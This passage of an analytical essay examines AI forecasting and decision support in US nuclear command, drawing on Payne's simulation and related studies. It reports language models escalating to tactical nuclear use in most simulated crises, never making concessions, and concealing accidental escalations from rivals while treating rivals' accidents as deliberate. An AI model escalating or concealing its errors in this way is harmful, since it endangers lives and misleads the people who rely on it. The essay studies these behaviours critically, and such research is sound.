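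Peters gives the example of a war with China in which the United States considers destroying a naval base on the island of Hainan with conventional weapons. The model might give a 68% chance that China would respond with large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance that it would do nothing, a 10% chance that it would destroy the base in Guam with a nuclear weapon, and a 2% chance that it would use one against Hawaii. These numbers are only illustrative. Peters also imagines a President who orders a nuclear strike in response to Chinese nuclear use but doesn't want the war to grow. The commander would run several options through the model to see which was most likely to end the war and which was most likely to provoke a full-scale nuclear response.

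Peters concludes that if AI can predict an adversary's responses better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. That is hard to dispute, but someone would first have to show that AI can predict them better.

### What would the model need?

Peters lists what an AI would need to predict China's response: a model of how China makes decisions, profiles of its individual leaders, assumptions about its objectives, the current position of everyone's forces, and an estimate of how much each side thinks it has at stake. Satellites and other intelligence could supply much of the information about forces. The rest is mostly judgement, and the right answers could change during the war. For example, a government that started a war to take Taiwan might later be fighting to stay in power.

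Forecasters normally judge a model by comparing its forecasts with what happened. This works for rain because there is a new result every day. In Peters's example, the total chance of a nuclear reply is 12%. If the United States bombed the base and China did not use a nuclear weapon, forecasters would learn almost nothing, because that result is likely whether the true chance is 12% or 1%. They would need to see 24 such strikes in a row without a nuclear reply to reject the 12% figure at the usual 5% significance level (0.88²⁴ ≈ 0.047).

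Past crises are a poor test of whether AI can predict an adversary's response. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so software that always predicted "no nuclear use" would have a perfect record on crises since then. As with Petrov's alarm, the outcomes might also be in a language model's training texts, so it could give the right answer without predicting anything.

Smaller events would provide more results. Beijing regularly responds to arms sales to Taiwan, naval patrols and military exercises. Before each response, analysts could record odds from the model and from a group of China specialists, then see which were more accurate. This is probably the fairest available test of Peters's claim. If the model did worse than the specialists, there would be little reason to trust it about Hainan. If it did better, that would still be limited evidence, because protesting about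 a patrol is very different from deciding what to do after losing a naval base.

### Twenty-one simulated crises

Because there are no real cases, researchers have studied how language models behave in invented ones. In the best-known study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) from King's College London, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

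On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose what it would actually do. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 actions. Payne adapted the ladder from the work of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn and numbered the actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, with 0 for returning to pre-crisis positions, 100 for all-out conventional war and 450 for a tactical nuclear strike on a military target. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the numbers.

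Nine games had only a 40-turn limit, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. The wins in this table exclude games that models played against themselves.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Games won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Games in which it reached 450 or higher | 86% | 64% | 79% |
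| Forecasts within 50 points of the rival's move | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| Forecasts at least 200 points too low | 6% | 11% | 8% |

GPT-5.2 changed the most under a deadline. It reached 450 or higher in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its deadline games. Payne suggests that its training to avoid harmful outputs made it restrained, but that this restraint gave way when defeat was close and certain. Testing the model only in open-ended games would have given a misleading picture of how it behaved under a deadline.

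However, the deadline may not be the only cause. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate its effect from the rest of the scenario, and some of the deadline scenarios were much more alarming than the others. In one, the players read that the opponent was about to launch a massive nuclear strike and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, they read that defeat would destroy their political system and that "all options must be considered". A model that uses nuclear weapons in these scenarios may just be following the prompt.

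Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest action the models took was returning to their starting positions, which made up about 7% of moves.

The simulation also included accidents, in which the software raised a player's nuclear move by one to three steps and only that player knew that this was unintended. Each nuclear move had a 5% to 15% chance of such an accident. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games (86%), but that rate reflects the rules Payne wrote, not how error-prone the models were. The models' responses to the accidents are more informative. They never told a rival that a move had been a mistake, although the prompts invited them to consider it, and they treated their rivals' accidents as deliberate.

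Accidents also caused two of the three instances in which a player reached all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, and the software raised both to 1,000, the level for all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of the scenario that required decisive nuclear action.

### What happened in 95% of the games?

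Press accounts differ on what Payne's 95% figure measures. King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies it to threats. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports that weapons went off in 20 of the 21 games. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* first reports nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios, then gives the same figure for signalling. Peters also writes that the AI "employed nuclear weapons" in 95% of the simulated conflicts.

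Payne's paper uses the 95% figure for both nuclear signalling and tactical nuclear use. At least one side engaged in nuclear signalling in every game, and both sides did so in 95% of games. The paper later states that tactical nuclear weapons were also used in 95% of games. *Shall we play a game?*, Payne's (2026) own summary of the study, similarly reports tactical nuclear use in almost all games. The reports of nuclear use therefore match the paper.

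But the paper's count of nuclear use is probably too high. It includes every move at 450 or above, and two of those moves, at 850 and 950, are only threats to destroy cities. Payne seems to report three cases of a player making such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these were in three separate games and nobody used a weapon later, the count would fall from 20 games to 17, or 81% of all games. Some of the remaining uses may have been accidents, since the paper's table of results includes GPT-5.2's two accidental all-out wars.

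The figure also counts a game if either side crossed the threshold. If each player in each game counts separately, 76% (32 of 42) reached 450 or higher. Nuclear use was common in these games on any of these measures, but "AI used nuclear weapons 95% of the time" poorly describes how a single model behaved.

### Did the rules reward escalation?

In Payne's game, the player who took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, so a player who made a concession would usually lose territory. A lead of five points won the game. Threats against cities had their full effect on territory only after someone had used a nuclear weapon, which gave players another reason to use one. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, and civilian deaths did not affect who won.

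The models didn't see the scores for each action, but they could see the results each turn and adjust. In almost any game with these rules, a player would learn that backing down loses, so the models' refusal to concede is weaker evidence of an aggressive disposition than it first appears.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes games that turned out quite differently. AI players ran two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The players set their own goals and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. They avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again, this time without any demonstrations. Finally, League and Dawson gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and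 the players used nuclear weapons.

They ran each version only a few times, and they admit that they don't know which difference from Payne's design mattered. They hypothesize that escalation comes from the objectives in the game, not from the model's disposition. If they are right, this is a serious problem for Peters, whose model would need "assumed Chinese strategic objectives" as an input. A real Chinese government would also act differently if it had different aims, so it is reasonable for the model's predictions to depend on those aims. But a commander who read that there was a 12% chance of a nuclear reply would take it as a finding about China, when it might mostly reflect an analyst's assumptions about China's aims.

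Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, put more weight on the training texts. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on adversaries believing them. A model that learned about Chinese leaders from Beijing's public statements would partly be learning what Beijing wants Washington to believe. Good intelligence on what those leaders say about nuclear weapons in private could correct some of this, if the United States has it.

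### Other evidence about language models

Studies before Payne's also found escalation. *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in a war game and found that all of them escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases to nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a US-China crisis. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, their behavior depended heavily on how the scenario was framed, and they could not model meaningful differences between opponents.

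Peters's proposal relies on profiles of individual leaders, so it would fail if models could not model different opponents. Newer models may not have this limitation. Those in Payne's study described their rivals in distinct and fairly accurate ways, calling Gemini erratic, for example. But they had observed Gemini over many turns, whereas American analysts have never seen the current Chinese leadership in a nuclear crisis.

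More recent work suggests that the models' answers are also unstable. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again unchanged, changed the models' decisions. It also reports the main result of *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which is that telling the models to think in Japanese instead of English made some of them much less likely to advise using nuclear weapons. If a forecast about Hainan changed with the language of the question, it would be hard to tell which version reflected how China would respond.

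Analysts could ask the model the question in hundreds of ways and average the answers. That would remove much of the random variation, but the average could still be wrong.

### How well did the models predict each other?

Payne's models played the part of leaders, whereas the model Peters wants would advise a leader. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists. A model that uses nuclear weapons when told to win a game might still forecast accurately when that is its only task.

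The most relevant part of the study for Peters is therefore its test of prediction, which received little press attention. Every turn, each model predicted its rival's next move, and the predictions were compared with the actual moves. They fell within 50 points between 51% and 66% of the time, depending on the model. This standard is generous for conventional war. Large military exercises score 40 and a full-scale assault scores 80, so a model that predicted exercises would have met the standard even if its rival launched a full-scale assault.

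Between 6% and 11% of forecasts were at least 200 points too low, and some of these errors came at critical moments. In one game, Claude was close to total victory with two turns left. Although its written assessment mentioned that desperation might make GPT-5.2 use nuclear weapons, Claude forecast only a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy cities and won. In another game, Gemini forecast an all-out conventional effort on the turn when GPT-5.2 chose its campaign of tactical nuclear strikes.

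These mistakes are understandable because GPT-5.2 had been restrained for many turns, and predicting more restraint had usually been correct. A Chinese leadership that had endured weeks of conventional strikes without using nuclear weapons would be hard to predict for the same reason.

The models also had advantages that Peters's model would lack. They were given the rules and their rivals' recent moves, and they were predicting other language models that had probably learned from many of the same texts. A small group of foreign leaders trying to conceal their plans is presumably harder to predict. But newer models have replaced all three that Payne used, and they might forecast better. Twenty-one games are also too few to establish much about rare mistakes. Rerunning the forecasts with newer models, and scoring nuclear and conventional moves separately, would be more useful to Peters than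 another count of how often the models launch.

### Are human war games any better?

Advocates of AI can reply that human war games can't be checked against a real nuclear war either, yet governments have relied on them for decades.

League and Dawson give more reasons for doubt. Most human games are run only a few times, the players' backgrounds affect the results in ways that are hard to measure, and games encourage players to act when real leaders might wait. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official on the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk in *Nukes and AI* that some people just like to pretend to use nuclear weapons and that scenarios are sometimes contrived. For example, designers who want to study how to restore peace after nuclear use need somebody to use a nuclear weapon first.

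This reply shows that human games are weak evidence, but it doesn't make the AI games stronger. Panda and Reddie argue that games between language models provide data on language models, while games between people at least provide data on human judgement. A retired American official playing a Chinese leader shares some things with a real one that software doesn't, such as a fear of dying and experience of working for a government. The organisers can also ask the players afterwards what they noticed and why they held back.

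Payne points out that models could play thousands of games, which would be far too expensive with people. Repetition helps researchers discover which features of a scenario change the result, but it doesn't establish whether real leaders would respond to those features in the same way. A biased model will also repeat its bias in every game.

### Using the forecasts in planning and in a crisis

An AI forecast may still be useful when nobody can verify it, provided people have time to question it. Panda and Reddie think language models could write scenarios, check them for inconsistencies, and help human players think through an adversary's possible responses. Vaddi says that writing playbooks for future crises took a great deal of human effort in government, and that AI might provide a decent starting point before people took over.

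Suppose planners studying the Hainan strike use a model to generate possible Chinese responses, and one is an attack on American missile-warning satellites, which nobody on the team had considered. They can spend a week asking China specialists whether such an attack is plausible, and they lose little time if it isn't. If it is, they have learned something important, whether the model's estimate of its probability was 5% or 25%.

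Planners can also change one assumption at a time and see how the estimate changes. If the estimated chance of a nuclear reply rose from 2% to 40% (invented numbers) when they changed China's assumed aim from holding Taiwan to saving the regime, they would have good reason to find out what would make Chinese leaders think the regime was in danger, and to avoid doing it. That would be true even though neither figure would deserve much trust.

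Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* for a stricter standard, under which no war game that uses language models should inform planning, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. A safety case is a documented argument that the system is safe for that purpose, with evidence that outsiders can check. For now, he thinks the games should be used to look for failures in AI systems that influence decisions. His standard seems too strict when a game produces a list of ideas that specialists will spend a week examining, but about right when it produces a percentage that a commander would use to choose between nuclear strikes.

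Peters's second example, in which a commander compares strike options after Chinese nuclear use, is much closer to that. The commander might have hours rather than minutes, which would allow some review, but the specialists best able to question the assumptions would also be dealing with the war. The figures would be tempting to use because everyone on the call would want to know which option was least likely to lead to a nuclear attack on an American city.

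A model that exaggerates the danger of every option by the same amount will still rank them correctly, and a ranking may be all the commander needs. The exaggeration might be the same for two similar strikes on ships at sea. It is less likely to be the same for a strike on ships and a strike near Beijing, because the choice of target could change what Chinese leaders believe they are fighting for, which is one of the model's starting assumptions.

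Planners could do some of this work in advance by attaching to each prepared option a short list of likely Chinese responses and the assumptions behind it, without the percentages. An officer could then tell the President that the analysis assumes Chinese leaders do not believe the United States is trying to overthrow them, and the President could ask whether that is still true.

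## What role for AI follows from each strategic objective?

A forecast of China's response is useful only if it helps a President achieve an objective. A President trying to end a war would want different forecasts from one trying to destroy China's nuclear forces, and could tolerate different errors. In the CSIS commentary, Williams makes a similar point about AI in the whole command system. She writes that debates over whether to use it risk missing "the bigger picture", and that AI will have a role, "but it should be tied to strategic objectives and the new threat environment".

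She doesn't say which role goes with which objective. She recommends a "hybrid approach", somewhere between Lowther and McGiffin, who want much more automation, and Saltini, who worries that AI models are opaque, unpredictable and vulnerable to cyberattack. In her approach, AI should help people make decisions but never make them itself. That is sensible, but she reaches it by taking a middle position on the technology, and someone with no views on strategy could agree with it.

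In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin sets out a related principle that nobody can judge the risks and benefits of AI in nuclear command without considering a country's nuclear posture, which includes its forces, command arrangements, doctrine and priorities. Suppose two countries use the same warning software and get false alarms at the same rate. One keeps its missiles in silos and plans to fire them before an attack lands, while the other relies on submarines and plans to wait. A false alarm could lead the first country to start a nuclear war, but in the second it might only frighten the President.

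### From an objective to a task

Neither Williams nor Lin sets out a procedure, but their claims suggest one:

1. State what the nuclear forces are supposed to achieve.
2. Identify the decision a President would have to make to achieve it.
3. List the questions the President would need answered.
4. Estimate how much time there would be.
5. Work out which mistakes would be tolerable, and how often.
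6. Ask whether AI could answer any of the questions in that time without making too many of those mistakes.

The answer at the end may be that AI has no useful task, or that a better radio would help more.

It would be easy to skip the fifth step and simply ask for the most accurate software available. But how accurate an alert has to be depends on what people will do with it. Suppose acting on a false alarm does an amount of harm *F*, and failing to act on a real attack does an amount of harm *M*. If *p* is the chance that the alarm is real, acting is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as:

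*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

Getting bombers off the ground and moving the President somewhere safer do fairly little harm if the alarm is false. If failing to take these steps in a real attack would be 200 times worse than taking them in a false alarm, it makes sense to act on any alarm with more than about a 0.5% chance of being real. Alerts from the single sensor in the earlier example would meet this threshold even in a calm period, when only about 1% of them were real.

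Launching ICBMs is different because doing so on a false alarm would start a nuclear war. If submarines could still retaliate, the United States could wait out a real attack and lose its ICBMs but not its ability to respond. If a mistaken launch would be 1,000 times worse than losing the ICBMs, the alarm would have to be more than 99.9% likely to be real to justify launching. The same sensor would not meet that threshold even in a crisis, when about 99% of its alerts would be real.

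These ratios are invented, and nobody can really measure such harms on a single scale. Scrambling bombers also carries risk. *Nuclear decisionmaking, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies*, a study from a US nuclear weapons laboratory by Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky (2022), points out that dispersing forces to protect them can send a strong, unintended nuclear message. But the calculation shows why nobody can usefully judge the AI's accuracy until someone has said what the alert is for.

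The table applies the procedure to five objectives. The times are rough estimates, and the longer ones assume that somebody with authority survives and can communicate.

| Objective | Decision | Questions that matter most | Time | Mistake to avoid above all | Useful AI task, if any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assured retaliation after absorbing an attack | How to respond, and with what | Who attacked? Which forces and links survive? | Hours or longer | Retaliating against the wrong country | Estimate what survives and find working links |
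| Damage limitation by prompt strikes | Whether to destroy weapons before the adversary fires them | Where are the launchers? Is an attack really coming? | Minutes to hours | Starting a nuclear war because of a wrong prediction | Find and track launchers, but leave the prediction to people |
| Answering limited use while protecting allies | Whether to respond, and how | Was it authorised? What do allies want? How would a response look to the adversary? | Hours to days | Setting off a much larger nuclear war | Assess damage, trace reports to their sources, help allies confer |
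| Ending a war | What to offer, what to spare and when to stop | Can the other side's leaders still stop their forces? Are they doing so? | Hours to weeks | Treating a stray launch as a refusal to stop | Monitor whether forces are standing down |
| Retaliating after the leadership is killed | Who takes over, and what they may order | Is the President dead or only out of contact? | Hours | Retaliating for an attack that never happened | Help locate and connect successors, with no power to launch |

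### Absorbing an attack, or preventing one

A country that intends to absorb an attack before retaliating needs to know which of its forces have survived, and has little use for the few minutes that faster warning software might save. Hays suggests that AI could estimate what has survived by combining satellite, radar and signals intelligence, and could recommend sending messages through rarely used communication links. Such software would have trouble assessing submarines, because they stay quiet to hide and their silence is weak evidence that they have been lost.

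Nobody has data on a command network after a nuclear attack, so these estimates might well be poor. But officers could test a suggested link by sending a message over it, and a wrong suggestion would usually delay them by minutes when they had hours. The computer doing this work would also have to survive the attack, so a much simpler program on board the E-4B might help where a large model in a distant data centre would not.

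The most valuable uses for this objective are probably in peacetime. Durkalec and colleagues suggest using new sensors and autonomous anti-submarine aircraft to test how well a country's own submarines can hide. If the aircraft find a submarine, the navy can change its patrols or equipment. This testing doesn't require anyone to trust a machine during a war.

Damage limitation requires far more from AI. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that if the United States had slightly old information about a missile launcher in a forest, it might need two or three nuclear weapons to be sure of destroying the launcher. If it could locate the launcher quickly, a conventional weapon already circling nearby might be enough. Scharre thinks AI is suited to this kind of recognition, and Vaddi points out that finding launchers this way might eventually allow the United States to keep fewer nuclear weapons.

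But software that finds launchers reliably enough to be useful in a nuclear war may still not be reliable enough to justify a first strike. Suppose an adversary has 100 mobile launchers and the software has a 99% chance of finding each one. If its misses are unrelated, the chance of finding all 100 is only about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). In a war that has already gone nuclear, destroying 99 of the launchers could save millions of lives. For a president considering whether to strike first, a 63% chance of leaving at least one nuclear-armed launcher intact is far too high.

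A President considering a first strike would also want to know whether the adversary was about to attack. AI is least trustworthy on this question, for the reasons Scharre gave at the CSIS debate, and a mistake would be catastrophic. For this objective, the procedure therefore leads to using AI to track launchers but not relying on it to decide that an attack is coming.

### Answering limited use and ending a war

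Durkalec and colleagues describe four possible responses to one or a few nuclear explosions in a regional war: a nuclear strike of similar size, a much larger one, a non-nuclear response, or restraint, which could mean continuing the conventional war as planned. Doing too little might encourage another attack and frighten allies. Retaliating would not undo the damage, and might be unnecessary if the attacked side was about to win anyway. Durkalec and colleagues write that the choice will depend mainly on political and military goals.

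AI can't supply those goals, but it could help with some of the facts. It could compare images taken before and after the explosion to estimate the damage. It could also help predict how an American response would look on the adversary's screens, which is partly a matter of physics. Durkalec and colleagues expect a leader to consider which option is least likely to resemble an all-out attack. The answer depends on which of the adversary's sensors still work. If American forces had already blinded most of them, even conventional long-range missiles might look like part of a disarming strike.

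Software could calculate where a missile would come into view of a known radar and which targets it might seem to be heading for. This is much easier to check than a forecast that Chinese leaders are 68% likely to respond in a particular way. The calculation wouldn't predict how those leaders would react, but the President might use it to rule out a flight path that appeared to threaten their capital.

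Consulting allies is harder to automate. Durkalec and colleagues think decision-support tools could help allies discuss alternatives and reach agreement, but warn that organisations using different data and algorithms could get contradictory results. Allies might then spend their time arguing about the software. They would at least know that they disagreed, whereas a single shared system could give them all the same wrong answer.

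The objective of ending a war gets less attention, and it changes what counts as a good target. Destroying an enemy command center might help win a battle, but it might also kill the only people who could order a ceasefire, or cut the communication lines they would use to do it. Someone would have to decide in advance that those people and lines were worth protecting, but a fairly simple database could then flag every strike option that would hit them.

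If the two sides agreed to stop, AI could look for signs that forces were standing down. Suppose one side launched a missile an hour after the ceasefire. A unit that had missed the order would be a plausible explanation if most launchers had returned to their garrisons, but less so if they had dispersed again. The President would still have to decide whether to wait, but would have better evidence than one missile track.

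By this stage, however, much of the AI might no longer work. Durkalec and colleagues note that some technologies available early in a conflict may be gone later, and that leaders' trust in a decision aid will depend on how it performed earlier. Plans for ending a war should probably assume that little more will be available than a voice line and a few people who know what they are trying to achieve.

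### When the leadership is dead

Automation seems to make the most sense when the people entitled to give an order are dead. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were leaving Presidents too little time, perhaps six minutes at most. They proposed that a President decide in advance how to respond to various attacks. AI would then detect an attack, choose the appropriate response from the approved list and direct the forces. In *Strangelove redux*, a critical report for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Field (2019) described this as giving AI "control over the launch button".

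Lowther and McGiffin gave more detail in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, their 2024 follow-up in War on the Rocks. After each election, the President would go through possible first strikes with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data quickly and show the President the response chosen earlier that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would authorise that response itself. The President could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the adversary about the switch.

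The meeting after the election is a good idea. Lowther and McGiffin point out that Presidents don't take part in the regular nuclear exercises, and Williams also wants better briefings at the start of a term. But none of this needs AI. An aide could write down the President's preferences and put them in the nuclear football.

Automatic mode is a poor match for the objective. As the 2024 article describes it, the system would respond when it detected incoming weapons, without waiting for the President to die or even for a warhead to explode. It would therefore automate launch on warning and remove the last person who might notice a false alarm. The President would also be most likely to switch it on during a crisis, when false alarms may be more common.

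They do include a safeguard, in which several algorithms of different designs would assess the data and a person would have to step in if the algorithms disagreed. This would reduce false alarms if the algorithms failed for unrelated reasons. But in that case, three algorithms that each recognised 99% of real attacks would all recognise only about 97% of them (0.99³). A person would have to step in for the other 3%, and the system is meant for a situation in which the people who could do so might be dead.

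They draw partly on Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s that a former commander of Russia's missile forces says still works. By their account, Soviet leaders would switch it on if they feared losing control of their forces. If the system then lost contact with the leaders, it would treat them as killed by an American attack and launch missiles that transmitted launch codes to the remaining nuclear forces. Public accounts differ on whether a duty crew would have to approve the last step.

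Perimeter, as they describe it, has a stricter condition than their own automatic mode because it waits until the leaders have lost contact. They also acknowledge in the 2019 article that the American system, unlike Perimeter, would assess the incoming attack and choose the response itself. The American system would therefore have to make more decisions than Perimeter, and make them sooner.

A reasonable argument for something like Perimeter is that leaders who know retaliation will follow even after their own death have less reason to fire at the first warning. Lowther and McGiffin think it may have given Soviet leaders this freedom to wait. A system that acted only after several confirmed nuclear explosions and a long loss of contact might do the same for a President. It could still go wrong if, for example, a limited attack happened to destroy the communications links while the President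 was alive and trying to negotiate.

Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, thinks the United States has much less to gain from automation than Russia does. He told ChinaTalk that Russia automated because its leaders did not trust their people to carry out a launch order. American commanders generally expect their people to obey, and the United States has planned extensively for the loss of its leaders. He concludes that removing people adds a lot of risk "for minimal benefit". He is describing Russian motives from the outside, but his point about the United States doesn't depend on that description.

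Britain instead uses "letters of last resort", in which, Hays notes, the Prime Minister tells the captains of its nuclear submarines what to do if all communications are lost. Like Lowther and McGiffin's plan, the letters record a leader's choice in advance, but a captain opens the letter and has time to consider whether the country has really been destroyed. There is no public evidence of an American equivalent. In 1997 the Pentagon removed submarine crews' ability to launch without codes from outside, and adopting such letters would mean restoring it.

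For the United States, a better and much more modest task for AI would be to help establish which successors were alive after an attack on Washington and which command posts could reach them. An error could still connect forces to the wrong person, so officers would have to confirm the successor's identity.

### Two crises and the same four questions

The difference that objectives make is easier to see in two hypothetical crises. In the first, American screens show several hundred missiles flying from Russia towards the United States. In the second, NATO and Russia have been at war for three weeks when a low-yield nuclear weapon explodes over an air base in Poland, and on the same day China is loading troops onto ships opposite Taiwan.

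The four questions that Williams expects a President to ask apply to both crises, but they call for different help.

| Question | Apparent mass attack | One explosion in Poland while China mobilises |
|---|---|---|
| Was it authorised? | There is hardly time to find out, and whether the attack is real matters more | This could determine the response, and there may be time to investigate |
| What is happening in the conventional war? | Is there a crisis that makes an attack more likely? | Was Russia losing? Can NATO succeed without nuclear weapons? Is China's move connected? |
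| What are the allies saying? | Do the radars in Britain and Greenland also detect missiles? | Do allies want retaliation, restraint or more protection? |
| How reliable is this? | Do independent sensors agree? | Which reports share a source, and which might the adversary have planted? |
| Useful AI task | Compare the display with the original sensor data and suggest innocent causes | Build a timeline, translate, trace reports and keep disagreements visible |

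In the apparent mass attack, the most useful software would only report, briefly, any conflict between the display and the sensors. Even a well-written page on Russian politics would be a distraction. If the sensors agree with the display, AI has little more to offer.

In the regional war, it is soon clear that something exploded. The United States has nuclear detonation detectors, mostly on GPS satellites, though Hays reports that their modernisation has lagged. Better detectors might help more here than better AI. The hard part is working out, from the thousands of reports that follow, who fired the weapon, on whose orders, and what China is doing.

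AI could sort these reports by time and show the source of each. If Chinese troops began boarding four days before the explosion, they were not reacting to it. Beijing might have known the explosion was coming, or might have planned to exploit the war anyway. If boarding began an hour afterwards, opportunism or alarm would be more likely. Durkalec and colleagues add that forces sometimes go on alert because military doctrine calls for it, without their leaders meaning to send a message. Analysts could ask the software for earlier occasions when Chinese forces behaved the same way.

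The software should preserve doubt when intelligence agencies disagree. Suppose two agencies think a Russian general acted alone and a third thinks Moscow ordered the strike. Summarising this as a "67% chance that the strike was unauthorised" would present three opinions as a measurement. The President needs to know why the third agency disagrees and whether the other two relied on the same intercepted phone call.

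A system built for one of these crises could do harm in the other. Fast warning software reduces a situation to a few numbers, which would hide the disagreements that matter in Poland. Software that gathers context and lays out competing explanations could delay a missile warning. The regional war could also turn into the mass attack if Russian leaders feared a disarming strike. Officers who had spent two days reading AI summaries would then have to switch to checking sensors within seconds, a change they would need to have practised.

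### Strategy can remove the need for AI

Changing the forces sometimes solves a problem better than software can. Lin gives the example of silo-based ICBMs, which an enemy could destroy on the ground. If the United States gave them up, it wouldn't need to launch them on warning, and a false warning would be much less dangerous. Lin doesn't say whether the United States should do this. Keeping the ICBMs but planning not to launch them on warning would have a similar effect, though an attack might destroy them.

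Despite its title, Lowther and McGiffin's 2019 article also makes a version of this argument. They list three alternatives to AI. The United States could build forces that would survive a first strike, for example by putting ICBMs on roads and railways, as Russia has done. It could plan to strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Or it could place missiles close to its adversaries, so that their leaders would have equally little time to respond and might agree to arms control. They find drawbacks in all three, and say that whether America chooses AI or another path is "not our primary concern".

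Survivable forces remove most of the need for fast software. Striking first would call for AI where it is least reliable. Putting missiles near Russia or China would shorten their leaders' decision time and give them a reason to automate.

Relying on survivable forces has its own technological risk. McGuire doubts that submarines hundreds of feet long can stay hidden as sensors and AI improve, and he would not bet on it even for the next five to ten years. Vaddi doesn't think the oceans are close to becoming transparent. Giving up the ICBMs would free the President from one short deadline, but if McGuire is right, it would also leave the United States more dependent on submarines that AI might help an enemy find.

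The same software would also have different roles in other countries. Russia has mobile missiles, which should make it less dependent on a quick launch, but it built Perimeter because its leaders feared that an attack would kill them first. China long relied on a small force that could survive an attack and retaliate, so it had little need for instant warning. If it is now moving to launch on warning, as the Pentagon believes, it will need fast and very reliable software for satellites with a short operating record, much as the Soviet Union did in 1983. American software that found Chinese mobile launchers would support American damage limitation but also give China another reason to adopt launch on warning.

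### Does the strategy-first argument hold up?

States have several strategic objectives, and these conflict. Vaddi explains that the United States wants its adversaries to feel confident that they could retaliate, because this makes them less likely to fire early. But if a nuclear war began, it would want to destroy as many of their weapons as possible. AI that tracks submarines or mobile launchers would make those weapons easier to destroy, but it would also undermine adversaries' confidence that they could retaliate. Whether to build it depends on which aim matters more, and the US government has avoided making that choice for decades.

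Some of the objectives are also secret, and the U.S. government is deliberately vague about when it would respond to an attack. Officials with the right clearances could still follow the procedure, but the public and most outside experts couldn't check whether they had followed it well. The government might be able to publish the list of questions that software is supposed to help answer without publishing the war plans.

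Presidents change strategic objectives during the decades that equipment stays in use. The satellites that will replace today's hardened communications network are due in 2032, after at least one more presidential election. Machine learning makes it harder to adapt to new objectives, because a model that learned from analysts which reports were important under one President will keep ranking them the same way under the next. Engineers could reduce the problem by keeping priorities in a separate list that officials can read and change, and by requiring a review of that list after each election.

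The argument also permits more than Williams probably intends. Lowther and McGiffin start from the threat environment, identify an objective (convincing adversaries that the United States will always be able to retaliate), and propose a machine that can authorise a nuclear strike. They tie AI to a strategic objective and still reach a bad answer. Their proposal fails at the later steps of the procedure, which are to decide how much error is tolerable and whether the task needs AI at all.

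A good objective doesn't make an unreliable tool safe. Few goals matter more than ending a nuclear war, but software that wrongly reported that the enemy was standing down could get a great many people killed.

A supporter of Williams could reply that AI tools must first meet a minimum standard of reliability, and strategy should then guide the choice among those that do. Lin offers a starting point for such a standard. He looks for low stakes, similar commercial development, time for people to review the output, a clear right answer to check it against, a system that works without the AI, and a way to limit the harm when the software fails. Predicting which antenna will break meets most of these conditions, while an automatic dead hand meets almost none.

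Lin says that an application makes more sense the more of his conditions it meets, but he doesn't treat them as a minimum standard, and he says they have no common scale. Counting conditions could mislead in a crisis, because software might meet four of them and still be dangerous if nobody had time to check it. For any AI whose output could reach a President during a nuclear crisis, it would be safer to require at least two of the conditions: that people can check the output in the time they have, and that they can carry on without it.

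The reply is mostly right, but reliability and strategy aren't fully separate. A warning that is 99% likely to be real is good enough for sending up bombers but not for launching ICBMs, so the minimum reliability depends on what the warning is for. Engineers can measure how often the software is wrong, but someone else has to decide what error rate is acceptable. That person can do so only if each tool is chosen for a stated purpose, which is far from guaranteed when the same software is already spreading through ordinary military intelligence.

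## Can strategy set the role of AI when the technology spreads on its own?

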